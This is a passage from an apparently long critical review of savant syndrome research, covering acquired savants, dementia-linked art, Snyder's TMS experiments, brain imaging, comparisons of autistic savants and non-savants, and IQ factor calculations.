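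*The effects of modality on BSL development in an exceptional learner* (Morgan, Smith and colleagues, 2002) tested whether Christopher's talent extended to a signed language, British Sign Language (BSL). He had 24 hours of lessons and conversation over eight months, and forty university students with a good second language took the same course. Christopher remembered single signs as well as several of the students did, but was significantly worse at understanding sentences. He also failed to fully master the parts of the grammar that depend on space, such as using a handshape to represent an object and moving it to show where the object goes.

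These results suggest that his talent for languages relied partly on abilities outside language. However, he was also at a particular disadvantage as a signer because he had trouble with planned limb movements. He also avoided eye contact, and signers convey part of their grammar with their faces. He had learned most of his other languages largely from books, but this one had no everyday written form.

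### How much a few savants can show

There is good evidence that savants can learn the structure of a field, at least in music. In experiments by several separate teams, NP, J.L., Miller's eight savants and the seven-year-old all did better with music that followed familiar rules. If NP's IQ scores are right, his case also shows that low general ability does not always prevent such learning.

There is less evidence that savants can create something new with these rules. It comes mainly from five musicians who outperformed children and one who improvised alongside a professional. The drawing experiments are also not fully independent, because Hermelin, O'Connor and Pring repeatedly tested much the same eight artists. If those eight were unusual, the results of the whole series would be affected.

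The best evidence that savants' knowledge stays within their field comes from calendar savants, who can name the weekday for a given date. Heavey compared them with people of the same age, verbal IQ and diagnosis, and found that the savants remembered more calendar-related items but no more of anything else. The evidence for musicians is mixed, since NP had trouble with whole-tone music while TR and the blind improviser did not. A stricter test would be to teach musicians like NP patterns of words or shapes that are as regular as a tonal melody, and see whether they learn them faster than other people with an IQ of 60.

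## Brain injury, brain stimulation and brain imaging

Nearly all the savants in these experiments had shown their skills since childhood. An "acquired savant" is someone who had no unusual skill until an injury or illness damaged their brain. Their cases suggest a different explanation of savant skills, that every brain already has these abilities and damage merely uncovers them.

### Skills that appeared after an injury

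The best-known acquired savant is Orlando Serrell, an American born in 1968. When he was ten, a baseball hit him on the left side of the head. He fell, recovered and went on playing. He did not tell his parents, so no doctor examined him. He had a headache for a long time, and after it ended, he noticed that he could name the weekday of a given date. He can also reportedly recall the weather on every day since the accident and, less consistently, where he was and what he did.

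Nobody had tested Serrell before the accident. His calendar skill is weak evidence that the blow released anything, since ordinary people can learn to name the weekday for a given date fairly accurately in under an hour, and some children teach themselves. A boy who began to remember every day in detail might also pick up the calendar. His memory for the weather is more surprising, and anyone could check it against old weather records. But Serrell has no known intellectual impairment, so even a proven skill would not show that high skill can occur with low general ability.

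Treffert and Rebedew's registry contains 32 acquired savants, a tenth of its cases. The lack of corroboration is a particular problem for these cases because the claim depends on what the person could do before the injury, which can no longer be tested by the time a researcher hears of the case.

*The Sudden Savant* (Treffert and Ries, 2021) describes 11 people whose skills, mostly in art, had supposedly appeared without any injury or disability. They filled in an online questionnaire, and nobody tested their skills. The paper defines a sudden savant as someone with no earlier interest in the skill, yet three of the 11 reported an earlier interest, and for one of them it had been a main hobby. Ten said they had improved since the skill appeared, and four spent eight hours a day on it, so practice could explain much of their ability. The paper also describes a man, not counted among the 11,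 who remembered speaking perfect German for about 20 minutes after a stranger insisted that he could.

Neurologists see some patients who develop new abilities after head injuries. Hoffmann, King and Ross (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, reviewed 73 people referred by their doctors to a neurology clinic, most of them men and many of them combat veterans. Nine had what the researchers called superlative abilities. They included two visual artists, a stand-up comedian, a person newly fluent in five languages and someone who reported clairvoyance. Some could show artworks or published books, but for others the only evidence was their own report. The researchers recognised none of the 73 as savants and had no comparison group. The abilities had appeared months to decades after the injury, and in that time some people without a brain injury would also have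 taken up painting or comedy.

*Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* (2021), an earlier paper co-written by Hoffmann, describes a 40-year-old man who, after an all-terrain vehicle accident, developed new abilities in painting, music, philosophy, public speaking, cooking and performing. Such a wide range looks more like a change in his energy or interests than the release of one hidden skill.

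### Patients who began to paint

The evidence from dementia is better because doctors have examined whole groups of patients, not just remarkable people who contacted them. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that destroy the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, which lie behind the temples. Patients gradually lose language or normal social behaviour. In one form, semantic dementia, they lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean.

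The American neurologist Bruce Miller and his colleagues interviewed 69 patients about their visual abilities for *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998). Five had become artists early in the disease. They kept their visual skills, although their language and social skills were severely impaired. In four of them, the disease had affected the front of the temporal lobes but spared part of the frontal lobes.

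*Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Miller et al., 2000) compared 12 patients who had gained or kept a musical or artistic ability with 46 who had not. The 12 did better on visual tasks and worse on verbal ones. This fits the idea that losing one ability can release another. But some of the 12 had only kept an old skill, and patients who still see well and have good spatial sense are more likely to keep painting even if no ability has been released.

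Miller also co-wrote a much larger study, *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023). It searched the medical records of 689 patients for a new artistic skill, a large increase in the amount of art a patient made, or a change in its style. Seventeen patients (2.5 per cent) had at least one of these. Only eight of them, about 1.2 per cent of all the patients, had taken up art with no earlier background in it. Seven had some earlier interest in art or music, and two were already artists.

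Even that 1.2 per cent may include people who would have started painting without the disease. Friedberg and colleagues did not report how many healthy people of the same age took up art over the same years, and retired people often do. The differences between forms of dementia are more convincing. New or changed art appeared in 6.7 per cent of patients with semantic dementia (8 of 120), compared with 1.6 per cent of the rest (9 of 569).

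Patients can also take up art without becoming good at it. Friedberg and colleagues collected work from 11 of the 17 patients, who often used bright colours and rarely focused on human faces. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* (2014), a review of artistic change in neurological patients, noted that clinical reports rely on subjective judgements of the patients' work. A new motive could also explain the change. In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, Didic and colleagues (2026) told one patient's story partly in his wife's words and described how his art became a way of communicating. Someone who is losing language has a good reason to start drawing, even if the disease has not released any hidden talent.

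### Snyder's theory of hidden skills

Allan Snyder, an Australian scientist, saw such patients as evidence that savant skills are latent in everyone. In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, Snyder (2009) argued that the brain processes much detail that never reaches awareness. To recognise a dog, for example, the visual system has to work out edges, shading and distances. The concept "dog" then blocks access to those details, so a person who tries to draw the dog can't use them. In savants, he argued, this blocking fails and the details remain accessible.

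Snyder thought that the left anterior temporal lobe, which semantic dementia damages, was largely responsible for the blocking. To support the theory, he also pointed out that savants across all cultures have the same few peculiar skills and usually cannot explain them, and that the skills can appear suddenly after an injury and fade when the person recovers. He added that people find it easier to copy a face when it is upside down and its meaning is less obvious.

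The theory suits drawing best, because the eyes supply everything an accurate drawing needs and most people still draw badly. It also suits absolute pitch well, since every ear separates sounds by frequency. Calendar calculation and language learning are much harder to explain this way. No sense organ detects the weekday of a date in 1990 or the meaning of a Finnish word, so a savant has to learn these or work them out.

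Some of the experiments on savants also count against Snyder's theory. Snyder wrote that savant performance "does not depend on active learning", but DG learned most of the dates of 1993 in under three weeks, and NP's memory for music depended on the music's structure. The theory also fits poorly with some findings from dementia patients. It implies that someone who has lost the concept of a dog should, if anything, show more of a particular dog's details, but two of Friedberg's patients with semantic dementia sculpted generic animals without the features of any species.

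### Switching off part of the temporal lobe

If concepts block access to detail, as Snyder's theory holds, then disrupting the left anterior temporal lobe should give ordinary people some savant-like abilities. Researchers can test this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. A slow series of pulses temporarily reduces activity in the area under the coil. Participants may also have a sham session for comparison, in which the coil does not stimulate the brain.

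Snyder and his colleagues first tried this on 11 right-handed male students and reported the results in *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003). The stimulation lasted 15 minutes. Before, during, immediately after and 45 minutes after it, the students had one minute to draw a dog, a horse or a face from memory. The style of the drawings changed markedly in four of the 11 students. Two of them also became better at noticing a repeated word in a familiar proverb.

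A change in style is not necessarily an improvement. Eight of the students also had a sham session, including only two of the four whose drawings changed. Because the group was so small, four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in ten to seven in ten.

Robyn Young, whose thesis described TR, led the nearest thing to an independent test. In *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain*, Young, Ridding and Morrell (2004) reported that savant-type skills improved in five of 17 people during stimulation. The gains were in memory, drawing, mathematics and naming the weekdays of dates. Testing several skills makes it more likely that someone will improve on at least one by chance. If each person had a one in ten chance of an accidental gain on each of four skills, and a gain on any one counted, about a third of the group would seem to improve, slightly more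 than five out of 17.

The number-estimation experiment is harder to dismiss, because its questions had right answers and it included a sham session for comparison. Twelve people saw between 50 and 150 items on a screen for 1.5 seconds and guessed how many there were. They made 20 guesses before stimulation, 20 immediately after it and 20 an hour later. Ten of the 12 improved immediately after stimulation, and eight of those ten were worse again an hour later. None of the eight showed the same pattern in the sham session.

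Snyder put the probability of such a result by chance at about one in 1,000, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. If only luck determined which of the three rounds was a person's best, the middle round would be best one time in three. It would be best in the real session but not in the sham session two times in nine (1/3 × 2/3). The probability that at least eight of 12 people would show this pattern is about 0.0012. Practice or tiredness might change how often the middle round was best, but if the effect was the same in both sessions, the probability could not exceed about 0.003.

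Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but participants' expectations could still have affected the results. Real pulses near the temple often make facial muscles twitch. If the sham did not feel similar, participants could have guessed which session was real and tried harder in it.

The improvement was also far from a savant skill. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that one participant came within five of the right number on 10 of 20 guesses after stimulation, up from three. That is a large gain, but half the guesses were still off by more than five. Sacks's story about the twins George and Charles inspired the experiment. They supposedly saw a box of matches spill and immediately said "111", the exact number. The story may not be reliable, but if it is true, no participant came close to matching the twins.

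Another experiment, with 14 people, tested the effect of stimulation on false memories. After studying a list of related words such as "pillow", "tired" and "dream", people often remember seeing "sleep" even though it was not there. Stimulation between learning and testing reduced such false memories by 36 per cent and left true memories intact. Boggio, Fregni and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Lobe Cortical Electrical Stimulation during the Encoding and Retrieval Phase*, also reduced false memories, this time with electrical stimulation. But Snyder and others from his centre co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent replication. Having fewer false memories is also quite different from being able to remember a whole sonata.

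Researchers outside Snyder's group have good evidence for one part of his theory, that the anterior temporal lobe handles concepts. Jung and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Enhancing vs. inhibiting semantic performance with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, cited a series of studies in which inhibiting this region made healthy people worse at tasks that depend on meaning. These results don't establish whether disrupting concepts gives people access to hidden detail.

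Snyder accepted in 2009 that his evidence was preliminary and that independent researchers needed to replicate it. No large independent replication seems to have appeared since. He also wrote that many factors could stop the method from working, which makes the theory difficult to refute, because a failed experiment might have used the wrong settings. The experiments have produced small, temporary changes in some people, but none of the students started drawing like Nadia.

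### What scans of savants have found

Savants' brain scans have shown little in common so far, which suggests that savant skills don't have a single cause in the brain. Kim Peek had no corpus callosum, but most people born without one are not savants, and many patients with damaged temporal lobes, like those of Miller's painters, never paint.

To test the idea that brain damage can release artistic skill, Friedberg and colleagues matched each of their 17 artistic patients with three others who had the same form of dementia at a similar stage. They found no difference between the groups in which parts of the brain had shrunk. They then used scans of 175 healthy people to see which areas become less active when the areas damaged in each patient become more active. If the damaged areas normally restrain these other areas, the damage might leave the others overactive. The method picked out a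 visual area at the back of the brain for all 17 artistic patients, which would fit the idea, but it also picked out a similar area for 45 of the 51 patients who had not taken up art. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

One patient happened to have scans 14 months apart, before and after she began to paint. Her brain's use of glucose fell in frontal and temporal areas and rose in several visual ones. These changes could have caused her painting or resulted from it, since painting exercises the visual system. Friedberg and colleagues had no repeated scans of a similar patient who had not begun to paint to compare with hers.

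A scan of a child with exceptional arithmetic is also hard to interpret. *Brain development of a school-aged boy with autism spectrum condition* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an autistic boy aged 8 years and 11 months, with an IQ of 54, and compares his brain with those of 110 typically developing children. He had less grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, in several areas involved in arithmetic, and a higher proportion of it in one area near the hippocampus.

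Grey matter normally shrinks in late childhood, so Zhao and colleagues suggested that these parts of the boy's brain had matured early and become more efficient. But they also cited studies that found better arithmetic in typical children with more grey matter in certain areas, and less grey matter in children with arithmetic difficulties. If the boy had had more grey matter than usual, that would have seemed to explain his talent just as well. He also has autism, an intellectual disability, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a hearing impairment in one ear, and any of these could be connected with an unusual brain. A better comparison would be with autistic children who have similar IQs but no talent for arithmetic.

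The boy's test results are more informative than his scan. Unlike M.A. and Peter, he did badly on Raven's matrices, scoring 50, and he got 58 on a vocabulary test. Yet he was in the top 5 per cent for his age on an arithmetic test. If the scores are right, his arithmetic was at least 1.6 standard deviations above average, while his IQ was about three below.

The arithmetic test was an easy one for first-year primary school pupils, so it could not measure how far ahead he was. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave him 20 harder multiplications, which he finished in five minutes. He got all ten two-digit problems and eight of the ten three-digit problems right. No other children did these problems, but few eight-year-olds of any IQ could do as well.

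### Damage that lowers one ability or many

Brain damage takes abilities away far more often than it adds them, and the losses are better evidence about the structure of intelligence. Gläscher and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, studied 241 people with damage to limited areas of the brain. They used a range of mental tests to estimate each person's general factor, *g*. Then, for each small location in the brain, they compared the scores of people with and without damage there.

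Lower general scores were associated with damage to a fairly small network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the nerve fibres that connect distant areas. Gläscher and colleagues suggested that general intelligence depends on these connections, because difficult tasks combine language, spatial ability and short-term memory. This would explain why damage to one bundle of fibres can lower many abilities at once. But a general score summarises several tests, so an injury will also lower it by disrupting a few separate abilities that depend on the same part of the brain.

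Damage elsewhere in the brain can be much more selective. A stroke on the left side can leave someone barely able to speak but still able to copy patterns with blocks, and a stroke on the right can do the reverse. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability using evidence obtained from the impact of brain lesions over abilities*, used this kind of evidence to compare explanations of why test scores correlate. Damage to a small area of the cortex usually lowers some abilities and leaves others alone. This counts against the theory that abilities correlate because each one continually supports the others, since losing one should then lower the rest. Protzko and Colom concluded that the evidence best fits two kinds of theory, one in which each test draws on a general factor and separate narrower ones, and another in which tests share many small processes, as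 Thomson proposed.

These studies show that an adult can lose one ability and keep another, but they don't show that a child could develop the second without the first. A woman who loses her language at 60 has used it for most of her life to learn arithmetic. The eight-year-old with an IQ of 54 was diagnosed with intellectual disability at two, before he had learned any arithmetic.

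## Comparisons of autistic people with and without savant skills

Brain scans have not explained why some autistic people develop savant skills and others don't, so psychologists have looked for the answer in how autistic people perceive, think and spend their time. Five explanations make different predictions about how autistic savants differ from other autistic people.

### Five explanations

The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé proposed that autistic people attend more to details than to wholes. A child who sees separate lines where others see a horse may find it easier to draw the horse accurately. If this explains savant skills, savants should focus on details even more than other autistic people do. Bennett and Heaton (2012) raised a difficulty in *Is Talent in Autism Spectrum Disorders Associated with a Specific Cognitive and Behavioural Phenotype?* Naming the weekday of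 a given date and improvising music both require knowing how a whole system fits together, which a focus on details does not obviously provide.

The Montreal psychiatrist Laurent Mottron thinks that autistic people are better at perceiving patterns. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) explains how this could produce a savant. Autistic preschoolers seek out material with recurring similar structures, such as letters, numbers and musical scales, and learn its rules without trying. Their brains also link structures whose parts match, such as notes and their names, so that one part brings the other to mind. Mottron calls this "veridical mapping". If he is right, savants should be unusually good at learning material full of patterns.

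Simon Baron-Cohen, a British psychologist, puts more weight on a drive to find rules, which he calls systemising. *Talent in autism* (2009) describes how unusually sensitive senses lead to close attention to detail, and how the person then searches the details for rules of the form "if p, then q", such as "if 1 March is a Sunday, so is 1 November". *The paradox of autism* (2011) lists calendars, grammar and musical notation among the systems that people can analyse this way. On this account, savants should have more sensitive senses and a stronger drive to find rules. Mottron and others objected in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* that English spelling and musical improvisation are often irregular, yet some autistic people excel at reading or improvising.

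Julia Simner, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, suggested that savants practise obsessively. Most people would get bored long before learning several years of the calendar, but someone with an obsessive urge to rehearse might not. If she is right, savants should be more obsessive than other autistic people, but no better at a new skill until they have practised it.

Happé also proposed, with Pedro Vital, that savants have more time for their skills. Most children give a lot of attention to what other people think and feel, but a child with little interest in this can give that attention to a piano or an almanac. If the proposal is right, savants should have poorer social skills than other autistic people.

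More than one of these explanations could be true, since someone with a strong drive to find rules also has a reason to practise.

### FC's musical calendar

The best illustration of Mottron's theory is FC, an autistic Frenchman whom Bouvet and colleagues began testing when he was 21. At six he knew ten words. As an adult he had an IQ of 68 but scored in the top 5 per cent on Raven's matrices, so he is another savant whose general ability is hard to judge. He has absolute pitch and named all 60 notes in a test. He also gave the right weekday for 18 of 20 dates and can do sums with four-digit numbers in his head.

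At a piano, FC explained his method for dates. C is Monday, D is Tuesday, and so on up to B for Sunday. The C above is next Monday, and the C below is last Monday. If he counts the black keys too, the 12 notes of an octave are the 12 months. Bouvet and colleagues tested him on 168 pairs of notes and weekdays, half of them mismatched by one step, and he made no mistakes.

He does arithmetic in hours, minutes and seconds. To add 1,728 and 2,932, he treats them as 28 minutes 48 seconds and 48 minutes 52 seconds. Together they make 1 hour, 17 minutes and 40 seconds, which is 4,660 seconds.

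FC said that he invented the musical calendar himself, and it links two structures with the same number of parts, as Mottron's theory predicts. But it can't explain his skill with dates, because knowing that Tuesday is D does not tell him that 18 September 1990 was a Tuesday. He still has to know how weekdays shift from month to month and year to year, and a shift of three days is also a shift of three notes. Converting a sum into minutes and seconds adds work, because he has to divide by 60 and then multiply back.

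FC took about 2.4 seconds to match a note with a day. Bouvet and colleagues thought this was too fast for him to be working out the match, but it seems long enough to name a note and count along the week. The notes may help him remember or count, or he may enjoy translating one system he knows into another.

### Questionnaires from 80 autistic adults

In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, James Hughes and colleagues set out to test all five explanations. In their first experiment, 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them and 31 controls with neither autism nor savant skills answered online questionnaires. One question was whether bright lights hurt their eyes, and another was whether they would want to know the technical features of a stereo before buying it.

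| Trait | Savants compared with other autistic people | Who predicted a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Social and communication skills | No difference | Happé and Vital |
| Preference for details over wholes | No difference | Frith and Happé |
| Sensory sensitivity | Higher | Baron-Cohen |
| Systemising | Higher on a 75-question scale, no difference on a shorter one | Baron-Cohen |
| Technical interests, mathematics and spatial imagery | Higher | Baron-Cohen |
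| Obsession | Higher on one scale out of four | Simner |

Hughes and colleagues concluded that the results supported the ideas of Simner and Baron-Cohen, who both co-authored the study. Their involvement doesn't justify dismissing the study, but it is a good reason for other researchers to repeat it.

The two autistic groups differed on four of the 17 scales in the questionnaires. Chance alone would probably produce about one such difference, so the savants probably did differ from the others in some way, though exactly how is less certain. The savants scored higher on an obsession scale that covers taking a long time to dress, worrying about bumping into people and believing in unlucky numbers. Hughes and colleagues suggested that the same urge to get things "just right" could drive someone to perfect a painting. But the savants scored no higher than other autistic people on another scale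 that covers repeated checking and too much attention to detail, which sound closer to perfecting a painting.

The savants' higher score for technical interests is partly circular, because one of the questions behind it asks whether people are fascinated by numbers, and 16 of the 44 savants said mathematics was their savant skill.

The lack of a difference in social skills counts against Happé and Vital's explanation, though not decisively. Hughes and colleagues calculated how much better "no difference" fitted the data than a difference the size of one found earlier between autistic people and winners of the UK Mathematics Olympiad. Most of the winners were presumably not autistic, so that difference was probably large. The calculation therefore provides little evidence about whether savants have slightly poorer social skills than other autistic people.

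A bigger problem is that nobody tested the savants' skills. People counted as savants if they said they had an ability beyond those of the general population. Of the 1,483 autistic people whom Hughes and colleagues invited, 553 (37 per cent) were listed as savants. Treffert guessed that fewer than 100 prodigious savants were known, so many of the 44 savants in the study were probably good at something without being prodigious.

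Self-reports can also create differences between groups. Someone who tends to agree with strong statements will report more skills, more sensitivity to light and more worries. Hughes and colleagues found that savants who listed more skills also scored higher on the technical scale, with a correlation of 0.43. They took this as a sign that the reports were reliable, but a tendency to agree would produce the same correlation.

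### Teaching people the calendar for 2015

In the second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught people without the savant skill of calendar calculation to name the weekday of a given date. The participants were 13 autistic savants who did not report having this skill, 10 autistic people without savant skills and 35 controls. They all spent about 35 minutes learning the calendar for 2015 online.

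Three short tutorials explained which months begin on the same weekday, why a given date falls one weekday later in June than in March and one later in September than in June, and why the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month share a weekday. The final test had 40 dates. Half were easier because they fell on the same weekday as the previous date in the test, in a month with a matching calendar.

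Controls got about 77 per cent right, savants 74 per cent and the other autistic people 58 per cent. These differences could be due to chance in groups this small. The difference in speed was clearer. On the harder questions the savants took 17.8 seconds on average, while both other groups took about 12. The three groups had done equally well on a set of two-digit additions, so the savants were not slow at arithmetic in general.

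Hughes and colleagues thought the savants were checking their answers, which would fit an urge to get things just right. That is plausible, but nobody measured checking, and the groups gave similar answers when asked about their methods afterwards. The savants may instead have found the task harder than the controls did, since they spent almost 50 per cent longer on the harder questions and were no more accurate overall.

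Hughes and colleagues also took the result as evidence against Mottron's theory, which implies that savants should learn such patterns unusually well. This seems unfair, because Mottron claims that autistic people notice patterns for themselves, and the tutorials explained every rule. A better test would be to give people old calendars without explaining anything and see who finds the rules. It would also help to choose savants whose skill involves dates or numbers, because a musician's sense of pattern may not extend to calendars.

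Simner's explanation predicts this equal accuracy for people who have not yet practised. We would also expect it if savants have a real talent for something other than dates.

### Obsession, ritual and absorption

Other researchers have disagreed about whether savants are unusually obsessive, partly because they have used the word for different things.

In the earliest comparison, published in 1991, O'Connor and Hermelin asked the carers of savants and non-savants 15 questions about repetitive behaviour. Autistic savants stood out on only two questions, about putting possessions in order and taking a strong interest in one topic, and not on those about routines, checking or hoarding. With 15 questions, at least two differences would arise by chance about one time in six.

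Howlin and colleagues found no difference between savants and other autistic people, but they used only five questions, which mixed repetitive behaviour with other traits such as sensory sensitivity.

Bennett and Heaton asked the parents of 125 autistic children and young adults about their children's behaviour and skills. The 52 whose parents reported a special skill scored 27 out of 35 on a group of questions about obsessions and special interests, compared with 24 for those without one. On individual questions, the skilled group stood out for becoming absorbed in topics that interested them, but the two groups did not differ in rigidity, rituals or obsessions. The skilled group was also no more sensitive to sounds, lights or textures, which conflicts with the finding in adults and with Baron-Cohen's explanation.

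Bennett and Heaton then tested three boys aged 10 and 11: a drummer with absolute pitch, a mathematician and an artist. All three scored highest on the attention and concentration tests in a memory battery, though the artist's score was only average. None seemed unusually obsessive. They were good at finding shapes hidden in pictures, which suggests attention to detail, but they completed sentences sensibly instead of focusing on the last few words. Someone who focused on those words might end "The sea tastes of salt and" with "pepper".

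The much larger study by Daniel and Menashe gave contradictory results on repetitive behaviour. In interviews, parents of the 712 savants reported slightly more of it than other parents did, but clinicians who observed the children recorded slightly less of it in the savants. Both differences were under a fifth of a standard deviation. Parents also reported the savant skills in these interviews, and those who notice one kind of unusual behaviour may be more likely to mention another. The clinicians' observations avoid this problem.

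Daniel and Menashe's results also count against the idea that savants gain time by ignoring other people. The savants had slightly better social scores than the other autistic children, and the two groups were equally motivated to be sociable. The savants' average IQ was 20 points higher, which could have hidden a small social disadvantage, but nothing suggests a large one.

So there is little evidence that savants have more rituals or compulsions than other autistic people, but somewhat more evidence that they become absorbed in a subject. Absorption could lead to skill through practice, but skill can also make a subject absorbing, as it does for many children who are good at football. Some skilled children also didn't practise much, according to their parents. In Bennett and Heaton's study, about 65 per cent of parents said that their child spent a lot of time on the skill, while 19 per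 cent disagreed.

### Twins and traits that autistic people share

Comparing autistic people with and without savant skills can miss a cause that nearly all autistic people share. Similarly, height helps people become professional basketball players, but it may not predict who succeeds among people who are all over two metres tall. In the questionnaire study, both autistic groups preferred details to wholes more than the controls did. This preference could help explain why savant skills are common in autism, even if it doesn't explain why only some autistic people have them.

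*Relationship between special abilities and autistic-like traits* (Vital, Ronald and colleagues, 2009) used general-population data on 6,426 eight-year-olds from a British twin study. Children whose parents reported a special ability had more autistic traits than other children, although few of them were autistic. Happé and Vital found that the link was strongest for repetitive behaviours and interests, especially those involving a focus on detail. Their data therefore supported attention to detail as an explanation for the link more than time freed by low social interest.

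The same parents described both the talents and the traits, so a parent who watches a child closely may report more of both. Comparing talented children with other children also cannot show whether genes cause the link, even when the children are twins. To find out, researchers must test whether a child's talent predicts autistic traits in the child's twin, and does so better in identical twins than in non-identical ones. Twin research does suggest that largely separate genes influence social difficulties and repetitive interests. If so, a child could inherit the autistic focus on detail without the social difficulties.

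*What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do with them?* (2025) reports that 40 per cent of parents whose children had an intense interest in letters mentioned, without being asked, that the child had an unusually good memory. The paper suggests that, because of this interest, children spend more time with letters and may also have more of the brain devoted to them, which would combine the practice explanations with Mottron's.

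### Ordinary learning or a separate ability

None of the five explanations requires a special mental faculty for calendars or music. According to Simner, and to Happé and Vital, savants learn in the ordinary way but practise far more. Baron-Cohen adds an unusually strong form of a drive that most people have, and Frith and Happé add an unusual style of attention. Snyder, by contrast, proposes that everyone already has the skills and that learning plays almost no role.

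Mottron's explanation is harder to classify. It assumes that savants have unusually good perception, but Mottron and colleagues also argue that savants use the capacity with which all children learn language. An autistic child may apply this capacity to calendars, musical scales or perspective, either as well as speech or instead of it. Savant skill would then be an ordinary kind of learning applied to unusual material. This explanation fits the experiments in which savants remembered music better when it followed familiar rules, but those experiments did not test whether the same capacity is used to learn language.

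Good perception alone does not seem to be enough to produce a talent. The Montreal team's *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* distinguished perceptual strengths, shown in tests such as telling pitches apart, from talents such as playing an instrument, which depend more on practice. People with an auditory or visual talent were no more likely than others to have a perceptual strength in the same modality.

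Savant skills most plausibly develop when an autistic child becomes absorbed in something full of patterns and learns a great deal about it. To test this, researchers would have to measure interests and perception in a large group of autistic preschoolers, then follow them to see which children develop savant skills.

They would also need to include children with low general ability, whom the existing comparisons mostly leave out. Hughes and colleagues recruited adults who could give consent independently, and parents described only about 5 per cent of Bennett and Heaton's skilled group as intellectually disabled. Absorption and practice can easily explain how an able adult becomes a fine musician. The skill of the pianist NP, whose IQ was about 60, is harder to explain this way. But if NP had spent years absorbed in tonal music, he may already have known most of the patterns in the pieces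 he learned so quickly.

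## What intelligence test scores show about savants

NP is puzzling because his playing seems far too good for a man with an IQ of about 60. We can use Spearman's theory to calculate how far a skill exceeds what a person's IQ would predict, as long as an IQ test measures that skill.

### How surprising is one high score?

In its simplest form, the theory is a single equation:

test score = (loading × *g*) + specific part

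The score and *g* are both measured in standard deviations above or below the population average, so the score has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1. The specific part is everything in the score unrelated to *g*, so its variance and the variance from *g* add up to 1. The variance from *g* is the loading squared, so the standard deviation of the specific part is √(1 − loading²). With a loading of 0.7, that is √0.51, or about 0.71.

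One autistic person in Howlin's study had an IQ of 64, which is 2.4 standard deviations below average, but scored 15 on block design, which is 1.67 above. If block design has a loading of 0.7, the best guess for this person's block design score is 0.7 × −2.4, or 1.68 standard deviations below average, about 5 on the subtest scale. The actual score was 3.35 standard deviations higher. The part of the score specific to block design has a standard deviation of 0.71, so this person's specific part was about 4.7 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 700,000 has one that large.

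This number is uncertain because IQ is only an estimate of *g*, and nobody knows whether block design has the same *g* loading in autistic people as in everyone else.

| Assumption | Chance of so high a block design score |
|---|---|
| IQ measures *g* exactly, loading of 0.7 | 1 in 700,000 |
| IQ correlates 0.9 with *g*, loading of 0.7 | 1 in 47,000 |
| IQ measures *g* exactly, loading of 0.5 | 1 in 2,100 |
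| IQ measures *g* exactly, loading of 0.3 | 1 in 160 |

Block design counts toward the IQ score, so this person's other scores must have been even lower than an IQ of 64 suggests.

The example is also a striking score picked from a long list. If each of the 87 people with subtest scores took 11 subtests, there were 957 chances for an unusual score. Even so, a specific part this large would appear in only about one such study in 750 if the loading is 0.7, whereas a large enough one would appear in more than a third of them if the loading is 0.5.

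The whole group is better evidence than this one person. In Howlin's study, 23 of the 87 people (26 per cent) had an exceptional cognitive skill, meaning a subtest score far above their own average. The equation predicts such a peak in at most about 2 per cent of people if every subtest has a loading of 0.7, and in at most about 8 per cent if every loading is 0.5. So the equation, with one common factor and ordinary loadings, describes these autistic people badly.

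The misfit does not refute the general factor, since the equation sets no upper limit on the specific part. It is evidence against the assumption that one set of loadings fits everybody. If 64 is a fair measure of this person's general ability, the misfit is also evidence against the idea that low general ability limits everything a person does.

### Whether the same factors apply in autism

Goldstein, Allen and colleagues checked the loadings more directly in *The Structure of Intelligence in Children and Adults With High Functioning Autism*. They analysed 11 Wechsler subtests for 137 autistic children and 117 autistic adults, and compared these groups with the samples used to set the test's norms. Wallace, Anderson and Happé (2009) report in *Information Processing Speed is Intact in Autism* that the subtests were less closely correlated in the autistic groups than expected. Weaker correlations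 mean lower loadings, and the lower rows of the table show how quickly a high score becomes less surprising as loadings fall.

There may also be a second common factor. In *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances*, Meilleur, Berthiaume and colleagues (2014) gave 46 autistic and 46 non-autistic people two visual tasks (seeing which way faint stripes ran, and a version of block design) and two auditory tasks (telling two tones apart, and comparing melodies). In the non-autistic group, intelligence explained any link between the visual and auditory tasks. In the autistic group, a link remained after the researchers allowed for intelligence. They called the extra factor *p*, for perception.

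If *p* is real, the equation needs another term for autistic people. Someone with a low *g* and a high *p* could then do well at both block design and telling pitches apart without a very large specific part for each. This would fit savant artists and musicians fairly well. But everyone in the study had an IQ above 70, so it provides little evidence about people like NP.

Block design may be a special case, because a high score may partly reflect the same ability to break up a picture that helps a person draw. Heavey described an experiment in which autistic people were unusually good at the task when they saw the pattern whole, but lost their advantage when the experimenters had already divided it into blocks. In a later experiment, autistic savant artists and artistically talented children both finished similar puzzles faster than people without artistic talent.

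### Do savants with higher IQs perform better?

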